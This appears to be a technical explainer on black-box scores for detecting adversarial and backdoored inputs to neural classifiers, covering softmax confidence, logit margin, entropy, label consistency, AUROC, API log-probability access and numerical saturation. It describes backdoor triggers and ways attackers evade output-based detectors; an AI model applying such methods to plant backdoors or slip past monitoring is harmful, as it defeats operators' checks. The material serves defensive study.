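# Black-box scores for detecting adversarial and backdoored inputs: confidence, margin, entropy and label consistency

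## Adversarial and backdoored inputs, and what a detector can see

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of road signs into "stop", "yield" and so on, or emails into spam and not spam. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Attackers can make them give a wrong answer in two ways. One is to alter an input slightly so that a normal model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial input. The other is to tamper with the model before anyone uses it, so that it returns a class the attacker chose whenever an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. An input containing the trigger is called a backdoored input.

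People who run a classifier, or pay to call someone else's, may want to catch adversarial and backdoored inputs before acting on its output. Black-box detectors try to do this using only the model's outputs. They mostly rely on four scores: softmax confidence (the probability of the top class), logit margin (how far the top class's logit exceeds the runner-up's), output entropy (how widely the probability is spread over the classes) and label consistency (how often the label stays the same when the detector perturbs the input and queries the model again).

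### From logits to a label

A neural classifier first computes one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose a road-sign model with three classes produces logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The label is "stop", the class with the largest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 104, 102 and 101 would give exactly the same result.

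If someone edits the image until "stop" and "speed limit" tie for the highest logit, a slight further edit can change the model's answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie, and much of what follows depends on where an input lies relative to it.

### Adversarial inputs

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker modifies an input at deployment to change the prediction while keeping the input similar to the original. If C(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, the attacker wants a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, for which C(x + δ) ≠ C(x). An attacker who has the model's weights can compute which way to move each pixel to raise the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step, while the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many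 small ones. Attackers without the weights can use the returned probabilities, or even the labels alone.

Since the attacker wants δ to be small, the search tends to end just past the decision boundary. Benign inputs must also be fairly close to a boundary, since a small δ can carry them across it. The two kinds of input differ in how much of the surrounding space lies on the other side. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that random noise five times as large as a successful attack typically changed the label of fewer than 5% of images. The boundary was close in only one or a few directions, and random noise rarely points that way.

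Some rough geometry helps explain this. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and random noise spreads its length over all 3,072 directions. Noise five times as long as the attack therefore typically moves the image along the attack's own direction by only 5/√3072, or about 9% of the attack's length, which is far too little to carry a benign image across the boundary. But if an adversarial image overshot the boundary by only 1% of the attack's length, and the boundary is flat, nearly half of its noisy copies would land back on the original side.

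Real decision boundaries don't seem to be flat, and their shape makes adversarial inputs even more fragile. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured the highest level of Gaussian noise at which at least 70% of an image's noisy copies keep its label. For goldfinch photographs and the image classifier VGG16, this noise level (as a standard deviation) averaged 0.0146 for benign images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones, a factor of about 13. They also measured it along a straight line from a benign image to its adversarial version, and it dropped abruptly at the boundary. A flat boundary should give roughly equal noise levels at equal distances on either side, so they infer that the boundary curves in favour of the benign class, which would put the adversarial image in something like a pocket.

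### Backdoored inputs

A backdoored input exploits a rule that the attacker put into the model. In BadNets, the original version of the attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and relabels them as the target class. The model learns both the ordinary task and the rule that the patch means the target class. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, trained one such model with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner as the trigger. It classified 97.35% of benign test images correctly, so ordinary accuracy testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's class, was 98.09%.

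NIST notes that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the rule and later present the trigger. Poisoning the data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, also list direct edits to the model's weights and malicious components in its architecture.

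Triggers come in several kinds, and a detector that works on one can fail completely on another. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the simpler kinds with the formula x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t, where the mask m sets how much of each pixel comes from the image x and how much from the trigger pattern t.

- A patch trigger covers a small region completely, like a sticker (m is 1 there and 0 elsewhere).
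- A blended trigger is a faint overlay, with m a fraction that lets the original image show through.
- A warped trigger bends the whole image slightly and adds no pattern at all; the standard example is WaNet.
- A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image, so there is no common pattern to look for; the standard example is ISSBA, which borrows from methods for hiding messages in pictures.

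Some attackers poison only training images that already belong to the target class, so that no label looks wrong. Researchers call these attacks "label-consistent", but the term is unrelated to the label consistency score.

### Why the two threats need opposite thresholds

Perturbing an adversarial input will probably change its label, because the label holds only in a small region around the input. A backdoored input will probably keep its label when perturbed, because the model applies the planted rule as long as the trigger survives. Guo and colleagues showed the second effect by multiplying all of an image's pixel values by increasingly large factors. On a backdoored model, confidence in the original label fell for benign images but stayed relatively steady for triggered ones. On a clean model it fell for both, so the steadiness comes from the planted rule rather than the trigger's appearance.

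A detector should therefore flag low label consistency to catch adversarial inputs and high label consistency to catch backdoored ones. The two threats have separate literatures. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on adversarial detection in vision sensors, describes a growing body of detectors that measure instability under harmless transformations, using entropy, variance and label changes. *STEP* (2026), on backdoors in audio models, describes consistency under perturbation as a main approach to black-box backdoor defence. A detector designed for one threat may pass the inputs that most need flagging when it is used against the other. Covering both threats with one score requires a low cutoff and a high one, and each adds false alarms.

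Both tendencies have exceptions, and some of them are large. On the adversarial side:

- Bell and colleagues found the order reversed on very small networks. For three single-layer classifiers of handwritten digits, adversarial images tolerated more noise than benign ones (12.22 against 1.92 in the most extreme case). Fooling these networks took such a large change that the result ended up deep inside the wrong class.
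- Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slid a mask across small photographs and averaged the output entropy. Most attacks gave clearly higher entropy than benign images, but four iterative ones, BIM and PGD among them, gave distributions close to the benign one.
- Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out that some attacks made without access to the weights end at a distance from the boundary.
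- An attacker can also aim for stability directly. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, did so by adding noise during the attack, and after about 100 steps the adversarial images were as stable under noise as benign ones.

The result for BIM and PGD seems to conflict with that of Bell and colleagues, who found adversarial images from the same two attacks to be very fragile on VGG16. Both results can be right, because one team added noise and the other covered parts of the image, and they used different models and datasets. Fragility probably has to be defined relative to a particular perturbation.

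The same goes for "stable" on the backdoor side. Pu and colleagues observe that triggered inputs can lie very far from the decision boundary, as with BadNets, whereas a faint blended trigger breaks easily and leaves its input less robust than a benign one. Strength matters too. With weak noise, their BadNets images disturbed the network less than benign images did, and with noise strong enough to wipe out the picture, trigger included, they disturbed it more. (Their method reads the activity of individual neurons, so it is not itself a black-box test.)

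### A filter in front of the model

Suppose a company uses an image classifier that another firm trained and hosts. The company can't inspect the weights and has never seen the training data, but it can send an input and get back an answer, which may be a full set of probabilities or just a label. Guo and colleagues compare a detector in this setting to a firewall. It sends each input to the model as it arrives, along with some altered copies, and either passes on the answer or blocks it, preferably soon enough for the answer to be useful. Some detectors assume that the company also has a few benign examples of each class. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) assumes that the defender can only query the model.

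"Black-box" here describes the defender's access to the model. The attacker may know much more. For example, a firm that sold a backdoored model knows the trigger, and someone who crafted an adversarial input on a leaked copy of the model had its weights.

Detecting adversarial or backdoored inputs is easily confused with two related problems. The first is deciding whether a whole model contains a backdoor. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, worked mainly on this problem. Teams received a mixture of clean and backdoored models and had to say which were which. They mainly looked for statistical oddities in the weights or searched backwards for a pattern that would trigger a backdoor. The second problem is finding the poisoned examples in a training set, which a buyer who never sees the data can't do. Reese and colleagues give roughly that reason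 for concentrating on finished models.

Filtering inputs reveals less about whether a model is backdoored than inspecting the model or its training data does. A backdoored model might run for months before anyone presents the trigger, and a filter that flags nothing in that time provides very little evidence that the model is clean. However, a filter can catch adversarial inputs, which can work even when the model and training data contain nothing suspicious. It can also help after someone has discovered a backdoor, since Reese and colleagues report that removing one completely without harming the model is an unsolved problem.

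### Detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags.

In an invented example, a detector scores ten inputs by label consistency. The four adversarial inputs score 0.20, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.90, and the six benign ones score 0.55, 0.81, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. The detector flags low scores because the threat is adversarial.

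| Flag scores below | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.70 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.91 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

AUROC (the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate) summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so random scores would give 0.5 on average. The adversarial inputs at 0.20 and 0.35 score below all six benign ones, the one at 0.62 below five and the one at 0.90 below three. That makes 20 of the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs correctly ranked, for an AUROC of 0.83.

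A detector built for backdoored inputs treats high consistency as suspicious. If it is given the same ten scores, the ranking of every pair reverses and the AUROC becomes 4/24, or 0.17. An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore means that the score is informative but the detector applies its rule in the wrong direction. An AUROC close to 0.5 is worse, because reversing the rule won't help. STRIP is a backdoor detector that blends other images into the input and looks for predictions that remain too steady. Guo and colleagues tested it on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its AUROC was 0.989 for BadNets patches, 0.498 for the sample-specific triggers of ISSBA and 0.475 for WaNet's warped ones.

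## Computing confidence, margin and entropy from what the model returns

Confidence, margin and entropy, unlike label consistency, need no extra queries, because the detector computes them from the answer the model has already returned. For a classifier with logits $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, they are:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_i p_i \qquad \text{margin} = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

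Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest logits, and $H$ is the entropy in bits. Suppose a four-class model returns logits of (9, 4, 2, 1) for one input and (3, 2, 0, −1) for another.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 0, −1 |
| Probabilities | 0.992, 0.0067, 0.0009, 0.0003 | 0.696, 0.256, 0.035, 0.013 |
| Confidence | 0.992 | 0.696 |
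| Margin | 5 | 1 |
| Entropy | 0.073 bits | 1.115 bits |

The first output is more certain by all three scores. A detector for adversarial inputs would normally flag outputs like the second one, because attacks tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie. A detector for backdoored inputs would flag outputs that are even more certain than benign ones, on the theory that the planted rule overrides everything else in the image. The experiments below only partly support each expectation.

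An entropy value depends on the unit. Many software libraries use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The second output has an entropy of 1.115 bits, or 0.773 nats, so a cutoff of 1 would flag it in bits but not in nats. The maximum entropy also depends on the number of classes. It is 2 bits for 4 classes and almost 10 bits for 1,000, so a threshold chosen for one model means little for a model with a different number of classes.

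Small probabilities can also contribute much of the entropy. In the first output, the runner-up has less than 1% of the probability but contributes 0.048 of the 0.073 bits.

### Outputs on which the scores disagree

Confidence doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Margin depends only on the top two. Entropy depends on every class, but it mixes the gap at the top with the spread in the tail. Two outputs can therefore have the same confidence and look quite different on the other scores:

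| Output | Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 1.11 bits |
| B | 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.60 bits |

If the threat is adversarial inputs, output A is more suspicious by margin and output B by entropy. Margin seems the better guide here, because an attack that has only just moved an image from one class into another should leave the original class a close second, as in A. B looks more like the output for an input that doesn't closely resemble any class.

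The disagreement can be much larger when there are many classes. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives 93.5% to its top class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. The entropy is 0.99 bits, almost the same as for an even split between two classes (1 bit), but the margin is 9.6, compared with 0 for the even split.

With only two classes, each of the three scores determines the other two, so they carry the same information. With more classes, the choice of score matters most when confidence is low, because the scores then constrain one another less. In a ten-class model, a confidence of 0.60 is compatible with any entropy from 0.97 to 2.24 bits, while a confidence of 0.99 allows only 0.08 to 0.11 bits.

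None of the three scores depends on which class is ranked first. If an attacker gets a stop sign classified as "yield" with the same probabilities as a typical yield sign, its scores will also match those of a typical yield sign. A one-query detector can therefore catch only attacks that produce unusual outputs.

### What each kind of access allows

The scores a detector can compute depend on how much of the output the interface returns.

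| One query returns | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| All probabilities | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Log-probabilities of the k likeliest classes (k at least 2) | Exact | Exact | A range |
| Log-probability of the top class only | Exact | A range | A range |
| Label only | Not available | Not available | Not available |

With label-only access the detector has to fall back on label consistency and pay for the extra queries.

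It may seem odd that probabilities are enough for an exact logit margin. The reason is that the natural logarithm of a probability equals its logit minus a term that is the same for every class:

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Subtracting the second-largest log-probability from the largest cancels the shared term and leaves the difference between the two logits. For the first output above, ln(0.99208 / 0.00668) gives the margin of 5. The result is accurate only if the interface returns enough digits (the rounded values 0.99 and 0.01 would give 4.6).

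The absolute size of the logits cannot be recovered, however, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the softmax output unchanged. That constant may help detect adversarial inputs. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, examined the logits of a network that classified 99.65% of handwritten digits correctly. The largest logit averaged 16.5 for benign digits, compared with 10.8 for adversarial digits from the iterative attack BIM, 8.8 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 3.4 for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The smallest logits were lower too, so the attacks seem to have shifted the whole set downwards, and softmax removes such a shift. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can raise the target class's probability more easily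 by lowering the other logits than by raising the target's.

Access to only the top k log-probabilities leaves part of the entropy unknown. Let $H_k$ be the contribution of the k classes that the interface returns, $r$ the probability left over, $p_k$ the smallest returned probability and $K$ the total number of classes. No hidden class can have a probability above $p_k$ or above $r$, and the entropy is highest when the hidden classes share $r$ equally. That gives:

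$$H_k + r \log_2 \frac{1}{\min(r, p_k)} \;\le\; H \;\le\; H_k + r \log_2 \frac{K-k}{r}$$

If the interface returned only the top two classes of the second output in the first table, the leftover probability would be 0.047, and the entropy would have to lie between 1.075 and 1.123 bits. The true value is 1.115 bits. Rescaling the two returned probabilities to sum to 1 before computing the entropy would give 0.840 bits, which is below the lowest possible value.

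The range can be much wider for a language model, which chooses among a very large number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose there are 100,000 tokens, the interface returns the top 20, those 20 have 90% of the probability, and the least likely of them has 0.2%. The hidden tokens then contribute between 0.90 and 1.99 bits to the entropy. If the top 20 had 99.9% of the probability, the range would be less than 0.02 bits wide. Top-k access therefore only slightly weakens a detector for backdoored inputs, which looks for very certain outputs, but it can weaken a detector for adversarial inputs considerably if that detector relies on entropy.

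### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

OpenAI and Google document at most top-k access for their large language models. A developer can use such a model as a classifier by asking it to answer "spam" or "ham" and reading the scores for the first token of the answer.

According to *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main interface, the output includes each token, its log-probability and a list of likely alternatives with their log-probabilities. The list covers the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a page in the documentation for OpenAI's Java library.

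Many requests can't use these fields. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to the model family as of late November 2026, tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without working through the problem first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so someone who uses either of them as a classifier has label-only access. Astra is the most capable model in the guide, so paying for a better classifier can mean losing the log-probabilities the detector would use.

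Google's interface is similar. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in the Gemini interface on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Google Cloud documents one setting to turn them on and another to choose how many alternatives to return, for which the reference pages of LangChain, a library for building on language models, list a range of 1 to 20. But a developer who moved to Google's newer Interactions interface found no equivalent settings and reported this on Google's forum in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

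An API can return an empty value for a documented field. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that the GPT-5.4 models returned a log-probability for the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. With that log-probability alone, we can calculate the exact confidence if the chosen token is also the most likely one, but only ranges for margin and entropy. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wanted log-probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels but got none after switching on structured output, which forces the answer into a fixed format. Structured output is an obvious choice for a classifier, so other developers could easily have the same problem.

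These reports concern older models, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since. A detector should still check every response for the fields it needs. If it treats an empty list as an entropy of zero, missing data will look like complete certainty.

Tokens also don't correspond exactly to labels. The runner-up to "spam" may be "Spam", and the margin between those two doesn't measure how close the model came to answering "ham". The detector should first add up the probabilities of all tokens for the same label, then compute the scores over labels. If no token for "ham" appears in the returned list, each "ham" token can have at most the probability of the last token returned, which gives a lower bound on the margin.

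### How well one query catches adversarial inputs

The standard baseline is confidence alone. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on two problems that involve no attacker: finding the model's ordinary mistakes and finding inputs unlike the training data. For the first problem, confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones on test images with an AUROC of 0.97 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs with 100 classes.

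The raw values were misleading, though, because wrong answers still had an average confidence of 0.86 on MNIST and 0.80 on CIFAR-10. The digit classifier gave images of random noise an average confidence of 0.91. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. A detector therefore can't interpret a confidence of 0.91 without comparing it with the same model's scores on benign inputs.

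The confidence baseline detected unfamiliar inputs less well when they resembled familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger (a model that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on) on newspaper text. Confidence detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for words from blog articles, which are closer to newspaper prose.

They also tried a version of entropy as the score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution. This equals the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, so it ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy. The results were close to those for confidence, which is consistent with entropy having only a narrow range when confidence is high. This suggests that the choice between the two scores matters less than whether to rely on a single query.

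Adversarial inputs are a harder problem because the attacker can choose how confident the wrong answer will be. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, note that an attack that stops once the target class reaches about 50% probability is often easy to detect, since benign images tend to score well above that. They then required the attack to find, within 1,000 steps, an adversarial CIFAR-10 image whose output had a divergence from uniform close to the benign average.

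| Allowed deviation from the benign average | Successful attacks | Size of the change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.43 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 |
| ½ standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 |
| ¼ standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 |

The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Neither column rises or falls steadily as the limit tightens, so the individual numbers are probably noisy, but every limit made the change at least 2.5 times as large. Hendrycks and Gimpel concede that attackers can bypass a detector based on the softmax output, but argue that it still has some value because it forces them to alter the image more. How much that helps depends on whether a person or another detector would notice the larger change.

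Some attacks produce confident outputs without trying to fool a detector. Aigrain and Detyniecki tested the confidence baseline on three attacks, using only adversarial images that the model did misclassify. The AUROC varied enormously:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| FGSM | 0.856 | 0.895 |
| BIM | 0.760 | 0.144 |

DeepFool stops close to the decision boundary, and its images had an average confidence of only 0.54. BIM images on CIFAR-10 usually had higher confidence than benign ones, probably because BIM can keep raising the score of the wrong class after the label has changed. Reversing the rule on that dataset would raise the figure for BIM to 0.856 but lower the one for DeepFool to 0.05. So even a defender who cares only about adversarial inputs can't choose whether to flag low or high confidence without assuming something about the attack.

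Aigrain and Detyniecki got much better results by training a small neural network on the logits. It reached 0.979 for BIM on CIFAR-10, though for DeepFool it did worse than plain confidence (0.890 against 0.950). They credit the information that softmax discards. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the network saw all ten logits and learned from examples of the same three attacks, while the baseline used a single number and no training. Training the same kind of network on the ten log-probabilities would have controlled for both differences. If it had done about as well, the constant that softmax removes would matter much less than they suggest.

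These experiments are several years old and used image classifiers far smaller than the models behind current commercial interfaces, so the exact figures are best treated as historical. The dependence on where the attack stops should carry over to newer models, because the attacker chooses the stopping point.

### When a small margin means a nearby boundary

Using the margin to detect adversarial inputs assumes that an input with a small gap between logits (the logit margin) is also close to the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary, or input margin, is the size of the smallest change to the image that would alter its label, and computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied when the logit margin can stand in for the input margin.

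Part of the link is simple geometry. The last layer of a typical classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features, with a weight vector $w_i$ for class $i$. In the space of those features, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, and the distance to it is:

$$d = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

If the final layer's weight vectors are all equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary in feature space. This may not reflect the distance in pixels, because the earlier layers may stretch the space around one image and compress it around another.

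Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its logit margin always ranks inputs in the same order as their distance from the decision boundary. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for any distance, some cutoff on the logit margin perfectly separates the inputs within that distance of the boundary from the rest. Without consistency, an image X can be farther from the boundary than an image Y but have a smaller logit margin. Any cutoff low enough to pass X then also passes Y, so no cutoff can flag Y alone.

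They then measured how close real models come to this ideal, using 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. For each of 10,000 test images, they estimated the input margin with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 if they are unrelated.

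For 30 of the 32 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two margins agreed on roughly 84% to 93% of pairs. The logit margin identified images whose predicted class could be flipped by a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. On the other two models, τ was 0.28 and 0.43, and the AUROC fell to 0.67 and 0.83. One of these two had 93.69% accuracy and was more robust than most of the others, so the trustworthiness of a model's margin cannot be judged from its accuracy or robustness. On five ImageNet models, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

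This is good evidence that the margin carries information about distance, but Ngnawé and colleagues wanted to flag benign images whose predicted class an attacker could easily change, not adversarial images. On every model, at least 99% of the adversarial images produced by their distance estimates did have margins below the cutoff for vulnerable images. That result was almost guaranteed, because an attack that searches for the nearest boundary produces images that lie almost on it.

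An adversarial detector with a cutoff high enough to flag both kinds of input would raise many false alarms. For a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) with standard adversarial training, a cutoff of 11.04 caught 95% of the vulnerable benign images, while 99% of the adversarial images had margins below 0.06. The model classified 81.85% of test images correctly, but only 36.91% under attack, so about 45% were classified correctly but vulnerable. The higher cutoff would flag most of these, giving a false-positive rate of roughly 40% or more. A cutoff of 0.06 would raise far fewer false alarms, but an attacker could evade it by pushing images slightly further past the decision boundary.

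Several other limits matter to a black-box defender:

- The results apply to adversarially trained models. In an ordinary model almost every input is close to a boundary, so there is little difference in distance for the margin to track.
- Checking whether a model is margin-consistent means attacking it many times, and the attack that Ngnawé and colleagues used needs the weights. A company that rents a model through an interface can't easily find out whether it has one of the 30 good cases or one of the 2 bad ones.
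- They could partly repair the two weak models by training a small network to predict distance from the internal features, which raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88 on one and from 0.83 to 0.94 on the other. A black-box defender can't read those features.
- Very long training may weaken the link, because the features of all the images in a class then tend to bunch around a single point.

If a smoothness guarantee limits the change in the logit margin to L per unit of change in the input, then an input with margin m lies at least m/L from the boundary. A large margin would therefore prove that the boundary is far away, but the boundary could also be far away when the margin is small.

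### Why backdoored inputs can look more confident than benign ones

For backdoored models there is an argument that confidence should move the opposite way. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector called DTInspector around it. ("Black-box" in their title refers to an attacker who can tamper only with the data. Their defender has both the model and its training set.)

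The argument is that the attacker needs the trigger to work nearly every time but can poison only a few images, because poisoning many would harm ordinary accuracy and attract attention. The model can learn such a reliable rule from a few examples only if it fits them very closely, which leads it to assign high confidence to the poisoned images.

Wang and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds how much the best achievable error on clean data rises when a model learns from poisoned data. The bound is a sum that includes, for each poisoned image, the difference between a clean model's loss on the original label and the backdoored model's loss on the attacker's label. If there are few poisoned images and the losses barely differ, the increase must be small, which they take to mean that the backdoor is weak.

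The theorem doesn't show whether poisoned images should get more confidence or less, because the loss difference enters as an absolute value. The evidence for the direction of the effect comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments. The step from error to attack success rate is also not part of the proof, but an interpretation they add after it.

In the main experiment, they gradually poisoned more of the training data in a BadNets attack. As the attack success rate rose, confidence on the poisoned images rose too, while confidence on clean ones stayed fairly stable. At a success rate of 85%, confidence averaged 0.95 on poisoned training images and 0.92 on clean images in the target class. They then increased the poisoning for six kinds of attack until each succeeded more than 95% of the time. In every case, most poisoned images had higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker can lower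 the confidence by poisoning less data, but this also lowers the success rate. DTInspector still worked against attackers who did this if the success rate stayed above about 70%.

Wang and colleagues had the whole training set, but directly comparing the most and least confident images was still unreliable. When they did this using the model's internal features, they wrongly flagged the clean models for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and missed one of the nine backdoored models. DTInspector adds a step in which it learns, for each class, a patch that changes the labels of the 50 most confident images, then applies the same patch to the 50 least confident. In a clean class, the patch usually changes the labels of both groups. In the attacker's target class, the confident images tend to be the poisoned ones, so the easiest way to change their labels is to cover the trigger. This has little effect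 on the less confident images, which have no trigger. DTInspector was correct for 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset.

Only part of this carries over to a filter that sees inputs one at a time. If a trigger activates the same rule at test time, the model should often be very confident in the attacker's class, although it may be less confident on new images than on the training images it was fitted to. A filter that flags only low confidence would therefore probably miss most working triggers. The ranking within each class and the learned patch don't carry over, because they need a large set of images and access to the model's internals.

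The gap between the average confidence for triggered images (0.95) and clean images (0.92) is also too small to be much use on a single input, because the two groups can overlap heavily. The clean average probably combines many values close to 1 with a few low ones, so any cutoff low enough to catch most triggered inputs would flag a large share of clean inputs too. An operator also couldn't tell from an unusually high score which threat they were facing, since the BIM images on CIFAR-10 had higher confidence than clean ones as well.

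## Where confidence, margin and entropy stop responding

Backdoored inputs, strongly attacked adversarial inputs and many benign inputs all produce a confidence close to 1. In that range the score barely changes, or can't change at all, even when the logits differ a lot. This saturation has several causes. The softmax function is nearly flat at high confidence, which a detector can undo by using the margin instead. Rounding destroys information that a detector can recover only from another part of the output. An attack may also continue long after the label has changed, and changing the score's formula can't prevent that.

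### The softmax curve flattens

With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin $m$, and its slope is easy to calculate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} \qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p)$$

| Margin | Confidence | Slope | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.00072 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000006 |

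Raising the margin from 0 to 5 adds 0.49 to the confidence, while raising it from 5 to 20 adds less than 0.007. Entropy also levels off, though slightly more slowly. Its slope in nats is $-m\,p(1-p)$, so at a margin of 10 entropy changes ten times as fast as confidence, but both slopes shrink exponentially.

Flattening alone doesn't harm the ranking. In exact arithmetic, a larger margin always gives a higher two-class confidence, so both scores have the same AUROC. Flattening causes problems when someone averages the scores or picks a cutoff from a short list. Cutoffs of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to margins of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, so none of them separates a margin of 8 from one of 15. This mostly affects detectors for backdoored inputs, because they look for differences among very certain outputs. Adversarial inputs that stop just past the decision boundary are less affected because they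 are on the steep part of the curve.

### Rounding turns high confidence into exactly 1

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of significant binary digits: 24 in 32-bit arithmetic, 53 in 64-bit, and 8 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. The top class then contributes exactly $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator, and with two classes the other contributes $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the gap between the two logits.

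In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$. If $e^{-m}$ is less than half of that gap, the sum rounds to 1 and so does the confidence:

$$e^{-m} < 2^{-24} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m > 24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$$

The same calculation gives 53 ln 2 ≈ 36.7 for 64-bit arithmetic and 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5 for bf16. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports matching "precision cliffs". Confidence already changes in coarse steps before the cliff. In 32-bit arithmetic, every margin from about 15.5 to 16.6 gives the same confidence.

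Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this problem Softmax Collapse. They studied it because it can halt training, but the same arithmetic also affects a detector that reads the outputs. They point out that subtracting the largest logit doesn't help. Subtraction prevents overflow, but this error arises when the software adds a tiny number to a large one.

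An interface may round much more heavily than the hardware. If it prints four decimals, any confidence of at least 0.99995 appears as 1.0000, which happens above a margin of ln(0.99995 / 0.00005) ≈ 9.9.

| Where the rounding happens | Two-class margin above which confidence is exactly 1 |
|---|---|
| bf16 arithmetic | 5.5 |
| Four printed decimals | 9.9 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 16.6 |
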